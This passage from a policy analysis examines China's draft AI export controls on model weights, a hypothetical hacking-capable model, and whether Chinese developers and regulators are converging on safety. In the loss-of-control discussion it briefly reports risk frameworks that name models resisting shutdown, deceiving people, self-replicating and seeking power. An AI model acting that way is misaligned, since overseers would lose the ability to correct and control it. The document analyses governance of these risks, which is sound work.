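The restricted group includes AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Defenders and attackers both need this ability, which probably explains why the ministries chose a licence rather than a ban.

Large models have their own restricted entry. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that it covers weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for faster training and use. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

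1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities are at a "global leading" level.

The first test has little effect so far. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ChinaTalk. Even a huge mixture-of-experts model can stay below the threshold because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 104 billion active parameters, would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If it used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token, it would get there after about 6 trillion tokens.

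The parameter test has more effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. A company could avoid the test by building a model with just under two trillion. ChinaTalk found in October that DeepSeek's models were all below that size.

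The "global leading" test is the hardest to predict. A model meets it if it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The ministries do not name an official ranking, and ChinaTalk notes that a top-ten place in even a narrow category might be enough.

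The rule could therefore cover cheap models of modest ability, such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, because of their worldwide usage. It could also make a model harder to export because it ranks among the ten safest, an odd result for a rule that officials justify partly on safety grounds.

A separate restricted entry covers models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. The first applies if the developer obtained the data legally from public sources. The second applies if the data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material, the model does not repeat it, the developer has taken security measures, and the data has not substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technology in the data's field. If the share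 is measured in tokens, the second exception could allow up to 30 billion tokens of important data in a training set of 30 trillion.

Accounts differ on how these entries fit together. The Straits Times describes the parameter and ranking tests as applying to models trained on important data. The law firm and ChinaTalk treat them as separate grounds for control, which would cover many more models. The second reading is more convincing because the law firm explains that the 0.1% exception does not exempt a model from the entry on large models.

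### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The Chinese state restricts open weights if the model is on the restricted list. In its explanation of the draft export controls, the Ministry of Commerce includes open-sourcing among the technology exports that would get automatic licences or similar treatment, so a company could export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

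For other ways of reaching foreign users, the ministry asks whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the export controls for large models |
| Lightweight version on a phone or other device | Outside those controls |
| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
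| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Public download | Export, with an automatic licence |

This is backwards in one respect as a way of preventing misuse, because a foreign bank that wants to run a model privately would have to wait for a licence, while anyone could download the same model once its developer had released its weights. Treating the two cases differently makes more sense as industrial policy. A company that sells private installations gives valuable technology to particular customers, and the ministry may want to know who they are. Open releases bring China influence, and officials seem willing to give up the technology in exchange.

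ChinaTalk also says the controls on frontier models are mainly about intellectual property, while those on hacking tools and sensitive data are mainly about state security. The ministry itself cites misuse, human control and unwanted spread of technology. Outside analysts tend to emphasise strategy. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the proposal as a response to Western rules on technological sovereignty, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

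Even with automatic licences, a developer would have to tell the ministry before publishing the weights, and officials could later slow approval or add conditions. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

### Where the draft stands

The public could comment on the proposal from 16 October to 15 November, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The ministries are not known to have adopted a final version by early December, so the proposed bans and licences do not yet apply.

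A registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they export any technology on the proposed list. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and whenever the ministry specifically asks. They must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced such a step, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

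Publishing weights does not fit the form well, because a public download has no single recipient and usually no price. The form does have a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account of the state broadcaster quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account published this on 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, so registration does not seem to have delayed either company for long. State media had an obvious interest in reassuring the industry, but later releases support the claim. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, even though the model is well above the two-trillion threshold.

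The ministry's explanation of the draft mentions no new penalties. China's existing regulations on technology trade provide for warnings, confiscation of illegal income and fines of up to five times that income, with prosecution in serious cases. A company that gives its weights away may earn nothing directly from the release, so prosecution or the loss of permits would probably deter it more than a fine.

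The ministry can move faster when it wants to. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* (2026) reports that on 30 November the ministry announced binding export controls on some walking robots and their software, effective 29 December. Exporters of those robots will need licences. The slower process for AI models may mean that officials are still settling the details, or that they are in no hurry while they can learn from registration what companies plan to release.

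### A worked case: a model that can hack

Suppose a Beijing start-up trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. The company sells access in China through an API, and three months later it wants to publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Step | Rules in force in early December 2026 | If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged |
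|---|---|---|
| Offer the API to the Chinese public | Security assessment and registration with the CAC, mostly concerning content and data; duty to report serious cyber incidents | No change |
| Offer the API abroad from servers in China | Data and cybersecurity laws; no technology export licence | Still outside the export controls for large models |
| Install the model for a foreign customer | Register with the Ministry of Commerce first | Apply for a licence |
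| Publish the weights | Register first, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did | Automatic licence if the model is restricted; no export if it is prohibited |
| Others copy or modify the weights | No practical control over copies abroad | No change, since the technology is already public |

At the first step, the CAC could ask about hacking ability, but no known binding rule requires testing it. If the start-up sold only to a few security firms, its service might not count as offered to the public, and even the content review might not apply.

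The second step shows a safety gap in the draft. A criminal in another country could use the API to plan an attack, even though the start-up had exported no technology. The draft leaves it to the start-up to stop such use.

Before publishing the weights, the start-up has to classify the model. With 2.5 trillion parameters, it clearly belongs in the restricted group, and its ability to find vulnerabilities may be a second reason to put it there. But it can also write malicious code, and AI technology for generating malicious code is on the prohibited list. The company would probably argue that the ban covers only specialised tools, not general-purpose models, though it is unclear from the published explanations whether that is right.

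A model classed as restricted could go online almost at once, but one classed as prohibited could not legally go online at all. The ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether they have to register, according to the full text of its answers in ITHome. A start-up with investors waiting for a launch would have a strong reason to choose the restricted category. It could strengthen its case for that category by removing offensive material from the training data, as Moonshot and Tencent have done.

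Under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, the Ministry of Commerce can still temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology that is not in the catalogue, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. If the registration form alerted the ministry to the model's abilities, the ministry could use this power before the weights were available to download. It would have to act quickly, and its officials would have to recognise the danger from a form that asks mainly about the parties, the technology and its use. A safety report from an outside tester would help much more, but registration is not known to require one.

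### What analysts expect

Webster argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. The export proposal came two months later and fits his view well, since the ministries listed the strongest models as restricted but made it easy to release their weights. He also reasons that the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by legal or other means, so officials evidently did not find the risk unacceptable.

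Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead the Chinese state to restrict open weights. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they post, so an activist with a private model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed. The best models are also expensive to run and have some political restrictions trained in. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

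Schaefer makes a similar prediction, but she thinks only a major security incident could reverse Beijing's policy on open weights, as she said in a Trivium China podcast recorded shortly after Xi's September visit to Washington. She thinks China's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that, after such an incident, the government would close access and share little about what had happened.

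The attacks known so far are a poor test of Schaefer's view. The Chinese-linked Vapor Panda campaign hit mainly foreign targets, so it gave Beijing little reason to restrict DeepSeek's model. An attack that used a Chinese open-weight model against a Chinese power grid or bank would be a much better test. If the authorities then suspended new releases within days and disclosed little about the cause, Schaefer would look right. If they ordered repairs and prosecuted the attackers while releases continued, her prediction would look much weaker.

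China might restrict open weights even without a disaster. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the dangerous abilities of Mythos, China might follow the US in judging them too risky to release. Evidence for this would be officials refusing to allow a release after a bad test result, with no attack beforehand. Given DeepSeek's new policy, a company could withhold a model before the state blocks it, and outsiders might not know whether officials had asked it to.

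ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July, imagines what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Mythos. It uses an invented model, GLM 6, and describes three possible outcomes:

- **"Let it rip."** Z.ai publishes the weights within hours. The release causes enough alarm that regulators quietly begin checking later models for cyber abilities, so GLM 6 becomes the strongest model that anyone can open without close scrutiny.
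- **Staged access.** Ministries and state-owned companies use the model first to find flaws in their own systems. Officials hesitate to approve a wider release because they would share the blame if it went wrong. The public eventually gets a weakened open version, while Z.ai sells access to the full one.
- **A black box.** The model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of what it can do.

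So far, events have fallen between the first two scenarios. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 gave security partners early access, but no ministry is known to have ordered the delay. Alibaba's decision to sell Qwen4-Max and release the weights of a smaller model resembles the end of the second scenario, though commercial motives explain it at least as well.

The first scenario would become more likely if Chinese developers kept releasing the full weights of models near the world's best at hacking, with only routine registration. The second would become more likely if ministries and state companies regularly received such models weeks before anyone else, or if the ministry began deciding licences case by case instead of granting them automatically. The third is harder to detect, because an unreleased model may be secret, unfinished or disappointing. The best evidence would be a company that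 kept buying computing power and hiring researchers while its public models stopped improving, especially if people who had worked on a stronger model confirmed that it existed.

Over the next few months, Chinese developers will most likely keep releasing open weights, but with more paperwork. Registration has not stopped even a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and the ministry has publicly committed to easy terms for open source. That commitment is less reliable over several years. Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies building on DeepSeek and Qwen face uncertainty about future releases.

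## Are the developers and the state converging on safety?

The developers and the Chinese state now warn of many of the same dangers, and both want more testing by outsiders. They disagree more about what the public should be told, and their rules for open weights could lead to opposite decisions about the same model. They mostly agree about the pace of development, since neither has proposed slowing it.

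Convergence means that the two sides have moved closer together, which can be checked at three levels:

- **Stated risks:** do they name the same dangers and define them in similar ways?
- **Rules:** would a model that fails one side's conditions also fail the other's?
- **Conduct:** do they act alike when safety costs money or time?

TC260 published its first safety framework in September 2024, and DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed their general safety commitments that December.

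| Point | Developers | State | Closer than in late 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | DeepSeek lists it as a systemic risk; Z.ai and MiniMax are pursuing self-improving AI | The 2026 framework describes models that resist shutdown, but no known binding rule requires tests for this | Yes in stated risks, hardly in rules or conduct |
| Open release | DeepSeek and Z.ai have published risk rules; Alibaba sells its flagship model and opens smaller ones | Encourages open source, warns of misuse and proposes export controls with automatic licences | Yes in general direction, but their criteria differ |
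| Outside testing | DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai have used outside testers; Alibaba and Moonshot have mainly published their own findings | Favours third-party checks, though required tests mostly concern content | Yes, more clearly than on any other point |
| Public disclosure | DeepSeek promises a model card with every release; other companies vary widely | Requires reports to the authorities, not to the public | Little |
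| Pace of development | Some have delayed releases, but none is known to have slowed training for safety | Rejects the American call to slow down and promotes rapid adoption | They already agreed |

### Loss of control

DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes self-replication and power-seeking, both of which TC260 named in its first framework. The 2024 company commitments referred only to severe threats in general, so DeepSeek has moved towards the state's position. Most other developers have not published comparable definitions. Z.ai and MiniMax also have recursive self-improvement as a goal, whereas the state's framework treats it as a reason for vigilance.

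The shared vocabulary makes the agreement look closer than it is. Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that the CAC released in March 2025. They call for companies to filter training data, label it consistently and attack their own models to find weaknesses. A Western safety team would recognise these methods, but their purpose here is partly to enforce the Party's control of information. China Media Project argues that the companies that signed the December commitments knew what "AI safety" meant to their regulator, because the CAC had been preparing the standards since at least February 2024.

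DeepSeek's four risk areas do not include forbidden political content. The binding rules on generative AI regulate content in detail but are not known to require tests for loss of control. A Chinese developer therefore works under two sets of rules that largely cover different harms. The two sets are compatible, but this does not mean they are converging.

### Open release

Both sides accept that companies should normally be able to publish weights and that some models may need an exception. This is a change for DeepSeek, which had no public conditions for withholding weights before December 2026.

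However, they would make the exception for different reasons. DeepSeek compares a model's dangerous abilities with those of other models, while the proposed export controls also depend on its size and its place in public rankings. A model with three trillion parameters and mediocre hacking skills could therefore count as restricted technology even if it were in DeepSeek's lowest tier. DeepSeek could also place a model at the frontier in biology in its highest tier, where it would normally keep the weights private, even if the model qualified for an automatic export licence.

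Alibaba seems to keep its best models closed mainly to sell access to them. A state restriction on large open models would hurt Alibaba less than it would hurt Moonshot, whose flagship is both very large and open.

### Outside testing and public disclosure

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cited research finding that Chinese labs acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. By 2026, Concordia AI had tested a DeepSeek model in five risk areas, and Tencent had hired two outside firms to assess Hy4 before releasing the final weights. TC260's 2026 framework also supports third-party checks, so the developers and the state have moved in the same direction on this point.

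Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that the state already requires companies to run and submit a battery of tests. These take many hours of staff time, the overwhelming majority of it spent on political content and social issues. Companies could add tests for hacking or resistance to shutdown to the same process, but regulators would first have to ask for them.

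The public may not see the results of outside testing. DeepSeek has promised to disclose more than the law is known to require. According to 程, its model cards will describe the training data, how the company handled personal information in it, and the reasons for the release decision. Moonshot chose to publish the effect of its cyber precautions, but Alibaba has offered mostly conclusions. Published safety results are still rare across the nine leading companies.

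Under the state's incident rules, information goes to regulators, and Z.ai now says it will publish software flaws through state databases. Companies could therefore disclose more to both the public and the state without the two sides becoming more alike. Companies would tell the public more about their models, while the authorities would keep control of information about incidents.

### The dispute over pace

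On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He offered independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, comparable to its employees' access, and asked competitors to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece that supports stopping the development of superintelligence. President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse.

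Chinese state media and officials also rejected the idea. CNA reports three responses:

- Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.
- China Daily called it a "coordinated play" the next day. It compared the three companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before deciding whom to invite.
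- Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said on the same day that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance.

The three objected to who was proposing the slowdown and who would benefit from it, but none denied that AI could be dangerous. Global Times even argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

#### Who would gain from a slowdown?

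The Chinese complaint has some substance, whatever Amodei's motives were, because an equal slowdown suits the leader better than the follower. Suppose a Chinese company is four months behind the American frontier and both countries halve their speed. The Chinese company would then need eight months to reach the point where the Americans are today, and it would be no closer to overtaking them.

Amodei also made the slowdown depend on keeping China behind. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and that they should keep the lead as large as possible. People she met in Washington concluded that the US needed stricter chip controls and measures against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Chinese officials regard foreign export controls as a safety risk in themselves,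 so from Beijing the proposal looks like a small slowdown for American companies combined with more restrictions on China.

Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough. When she asked how far ahead the US had to be, nobody gave her a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing a race makes Americans notice evidence of Chinese progress and overlook repeated tests that show Chinese models are behind. If she is right, Beijing has little reason to expect that accepting a larger gap would ever persuade the US to slow down.

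People outside China also suspect the American companies' motives. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the safety concerns are genuine. But he also said that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, and many of the cheaper models are Chinese. A company can have a selfish reason to give a correct warning, so the companies' commercial interest is more a reason to check their evidence and be careful about letting them write the rules than to dismiss the danger.

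#### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

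Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. This is a first, experimental attempt to slow recursive self-improvement. Two weeks is short, but restricting research use matters because a company can use a new model to build the next one long before it releases either.

OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The company also said its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

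Amodei still opposes a complete pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The six-week delay is about a third of the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for open models in May, so it is well within the limit he set for American companies. It came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. A company concerned only with profit would be unlikely to postpone its next product then, though Anthropic can also afford the delay with so much new money.

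OpenAI's proposed ceiling on capability could in principle suit China better than a speed limit, because it would stop the leading company first and let the others catch up. But someone would have to measure how far a model exceeded human intelligence, check compliance in both countries and decide when to raise the ceiling. China would be unlikely to leave those tasks to OpenAI or the American government.

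#### What Chinese developers have said

The Chinese developers have been much quieter than their government. The prominent reactions in September came from state media, the Foreign Ministry and the state security minister. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, reported the November announcements neutrally, including Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 additional staff to safety work, and quoted no Chinese company or official. The journalist 程 contrasted the American approach with DeepSeek's decision to keep publishing weights and manage the risks before each release, but the comparison was 程's own, not a reply from DeepSeek to Amodei.

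The silence is hard to interpret. The government had already opposed a slowdown, so a Chinese chief executive would contradict the Foreign Ministry by supporting one and gain little by opposing it. Developers have been more open about their ambitions. A co-founder of Z.ai told Musk on X that China would have a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu expressed more doubt in his personal blog post but saw no choice except to join the race.

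The developers' safety measures affect the pace of development only indirectly. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and MiniMax is holding back M4's, but both companies could keep using those models to develop the next ones. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe conditions for releasing a model and mention no limit on training. The clearest written exception is Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which allows for suspending development as well as deployment.

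The Chinese state delayed releases in 2023, and Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the delays lasted three to six months. Delayed releases are poor evidence that Beijing would slow training. As jacquesthibs notes, even the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion does not call for slowing down.

### Why did the developers become stricter?

At least four things could explain the stricter policies and releases of late 2026: stronger models, expected Chinese rules, customers abroad and EU law. All four could have played a part, and different companies may have had different reasons.

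**Stronger models** best explain Z.ai's behaviour, because the company delayed GLM-5.3 before TC260's third framework and the export proposal appeared. They probably also explain why Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba removed hacking material. DeepSeek's timing is less clear, because its latest model in early December was the smallest of its family. The company may have wanted a policy in place before it released V4.1-Pro.

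DeepSeek may have written its policy because it expected new Chinese rules. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* attributes the policy to stronger models and the third framework, and calls it a direct consequence of the change in Chinese attitudes. DeepSeek published the policy 80 days after the framework and 48 days after the export proposal, long enough to respond to both. The name of its new committee also echoes the phrase "science and technology ethics" in China's 2023 review measures. But a policy written mainly to please the CAC would probably include more about illegal content.

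A published safety policy could help a Chinese developer reassure customers and politicians abroad. A bank or software company may ask for evidence of safety testing before using a Chinese model, and according to Homeland Security News Wire, American politicians have spent months debating whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. This is a plausible motive for companies that depend on foreign users, but no developer is known to have named a customer's demand as its reason for publishing a policy.

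The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. A model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, even if it publishes the weights. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

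The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, names four systemic risks. DeepSeek's list is very similar:

| EU code | DeepSeek's policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Chemical and biological risks | DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear risks |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Little; both consider whether a model makes attacks easier for less skilled people |
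| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Little; both describe changing beliefs or behaviour on a large scale |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Little; both include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and autonomous AI development |

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", although DeepSeek treats it as interchangeable with "frontier risk", according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). DeepSeek's definition of loss of control is close enough to the European code's that its drafters had probably read the code or something based on it.

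That does not show that DeepSeek wrote the policy to satisfy European regulators. The code is one of the most detailed public guides available, so a company writing its first policy might borrow from it even if European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek could also have got the wording from Concordia AI, which helps write Chinese frameworks and called its review of DeepSeek's V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment". No Chinese company was on the Commission's original list of signatories to the code in August 2025. It is also unclear whether any of DeepSeek's models exceed the EU's computing threshold.

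The American announcements of 30 November cannot have caused DeepSeek to write a twelve-page policy by 3 December, though they might have affected the day it chose to publish. The policy's wording can show which documents the drafters probably used. Neither the timing nor the wording can show which pressure mattered most, and DeepSeek may have written one policy that would be useful in Beijing, in Brussels and to its customers.

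### The same risks, but different remedies

The main case for convergence between the two countries is Brian Tse's view that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks of AI. The evidence on stated risks supports him. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an observation that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests use some of the same methods as American and British ones.

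Tse was talking about experts, however, who do not decide when a company releases a model or what a ministry permits. His organisation, Concordia AI, also works with several Chinese developers, so he knows their work well and has some reason to want them taken seriously.

Kendra Schaefer's explanation fits the dispute over pace better. Schaefer, of Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but does not accept that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks its response to Amodei looked dismissive, but that people who consider only that response miss how much AI regulation China is planning. The same disagreement appears in the argument over distillation. American companies and officials want to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models, while China now argues that a ban would be an unfair trade practice and an attempt to preserve American dominance.

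On this reading, China would be more willing to accept limits that apply equally to both countries and do not depend on China staying behind. Trump and Xi's November meeting provides some support for this. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on joint guardrails, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so it is too early to say how much Beijing thinks it has promised.

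Testing is another possibility. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that powerful models should be tested whether they are open or closed, and that testing would have to include China to be effective. It thinks limited cooperation to prevent biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Such tests would not require China to accept a permanent American lead, but each side would have to trust the results.

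Schaefer's account fits Chinese scholars such as Zeng Yi less well. Zeng advises against developing superintelligence without guaranteed control, and following that advice would limit China's progress as well as America's. But the government has not adopted it.

### Do Western safety methods transfer to China?

Jacques Thibodeau, who wrote the essay *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, argues that Chinese AI developers and the state are not converging on safety. In a follow-up, he suggests that Chinese companies' view of superintelligence affects how they think about risk. Warnings about controlling AI far beyond human ability may have little effect on a company that does not expect such AI.

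Institutional differences also support his view. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* explains that Americans tend to ask what the worst possible user could do with an open model, while Chinese regulators concentrate on the service people use to access it. The Chinese approach makes practical sense because few individuals can run a trillion-parameter model. It works less well against a capable criminal group, and it will become less effective as smaller models improve.

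China also lacks the kind of independent non-profit sector that produced much of Western AI safety research. In the US, a few researchers with an unpopular idea can work on it for years with one wealthy donor's support. They can criticise companies more easily because they don't need those companies' business or a government's approval. China has capable independent testers, but Concordia AI works with the companies it assesses and Fangcun AI sells safety products.

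Ideas about AI safety seem to spread between countries more easily than institutions do. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four Western essays on advanced AI for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers. The items generally summarised the essays credibly and conveyed their urgency, but often avoided discussing competition with the US and control by the Communist Party. Chinese readers can therefore learn why Western researchers worry about AI, but may hear less about the political arguments. DeepSeek's use of risk thresholds, dangerous-capability tests and outside evaluation is further evidence that at least some Western safety methods are reaching China.

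*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests how the state could adopt Western companies' safety policies without copying Western institutions, by fitting them into China's emergency system of prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The paper also examines how China could extend its existing rules on generative AI to require dangerous-capability tests and stronger safeguards for riskier models. Regulators already know how to collect test results from developers and hold up a product until they are satisfied. Such a requirement could spread faster in China than in the US, where companies and politicians are still arguing over whether the tests should be mandatory. However, the results would probably go to the regulators first, and foreign users who download the weights might never see them.
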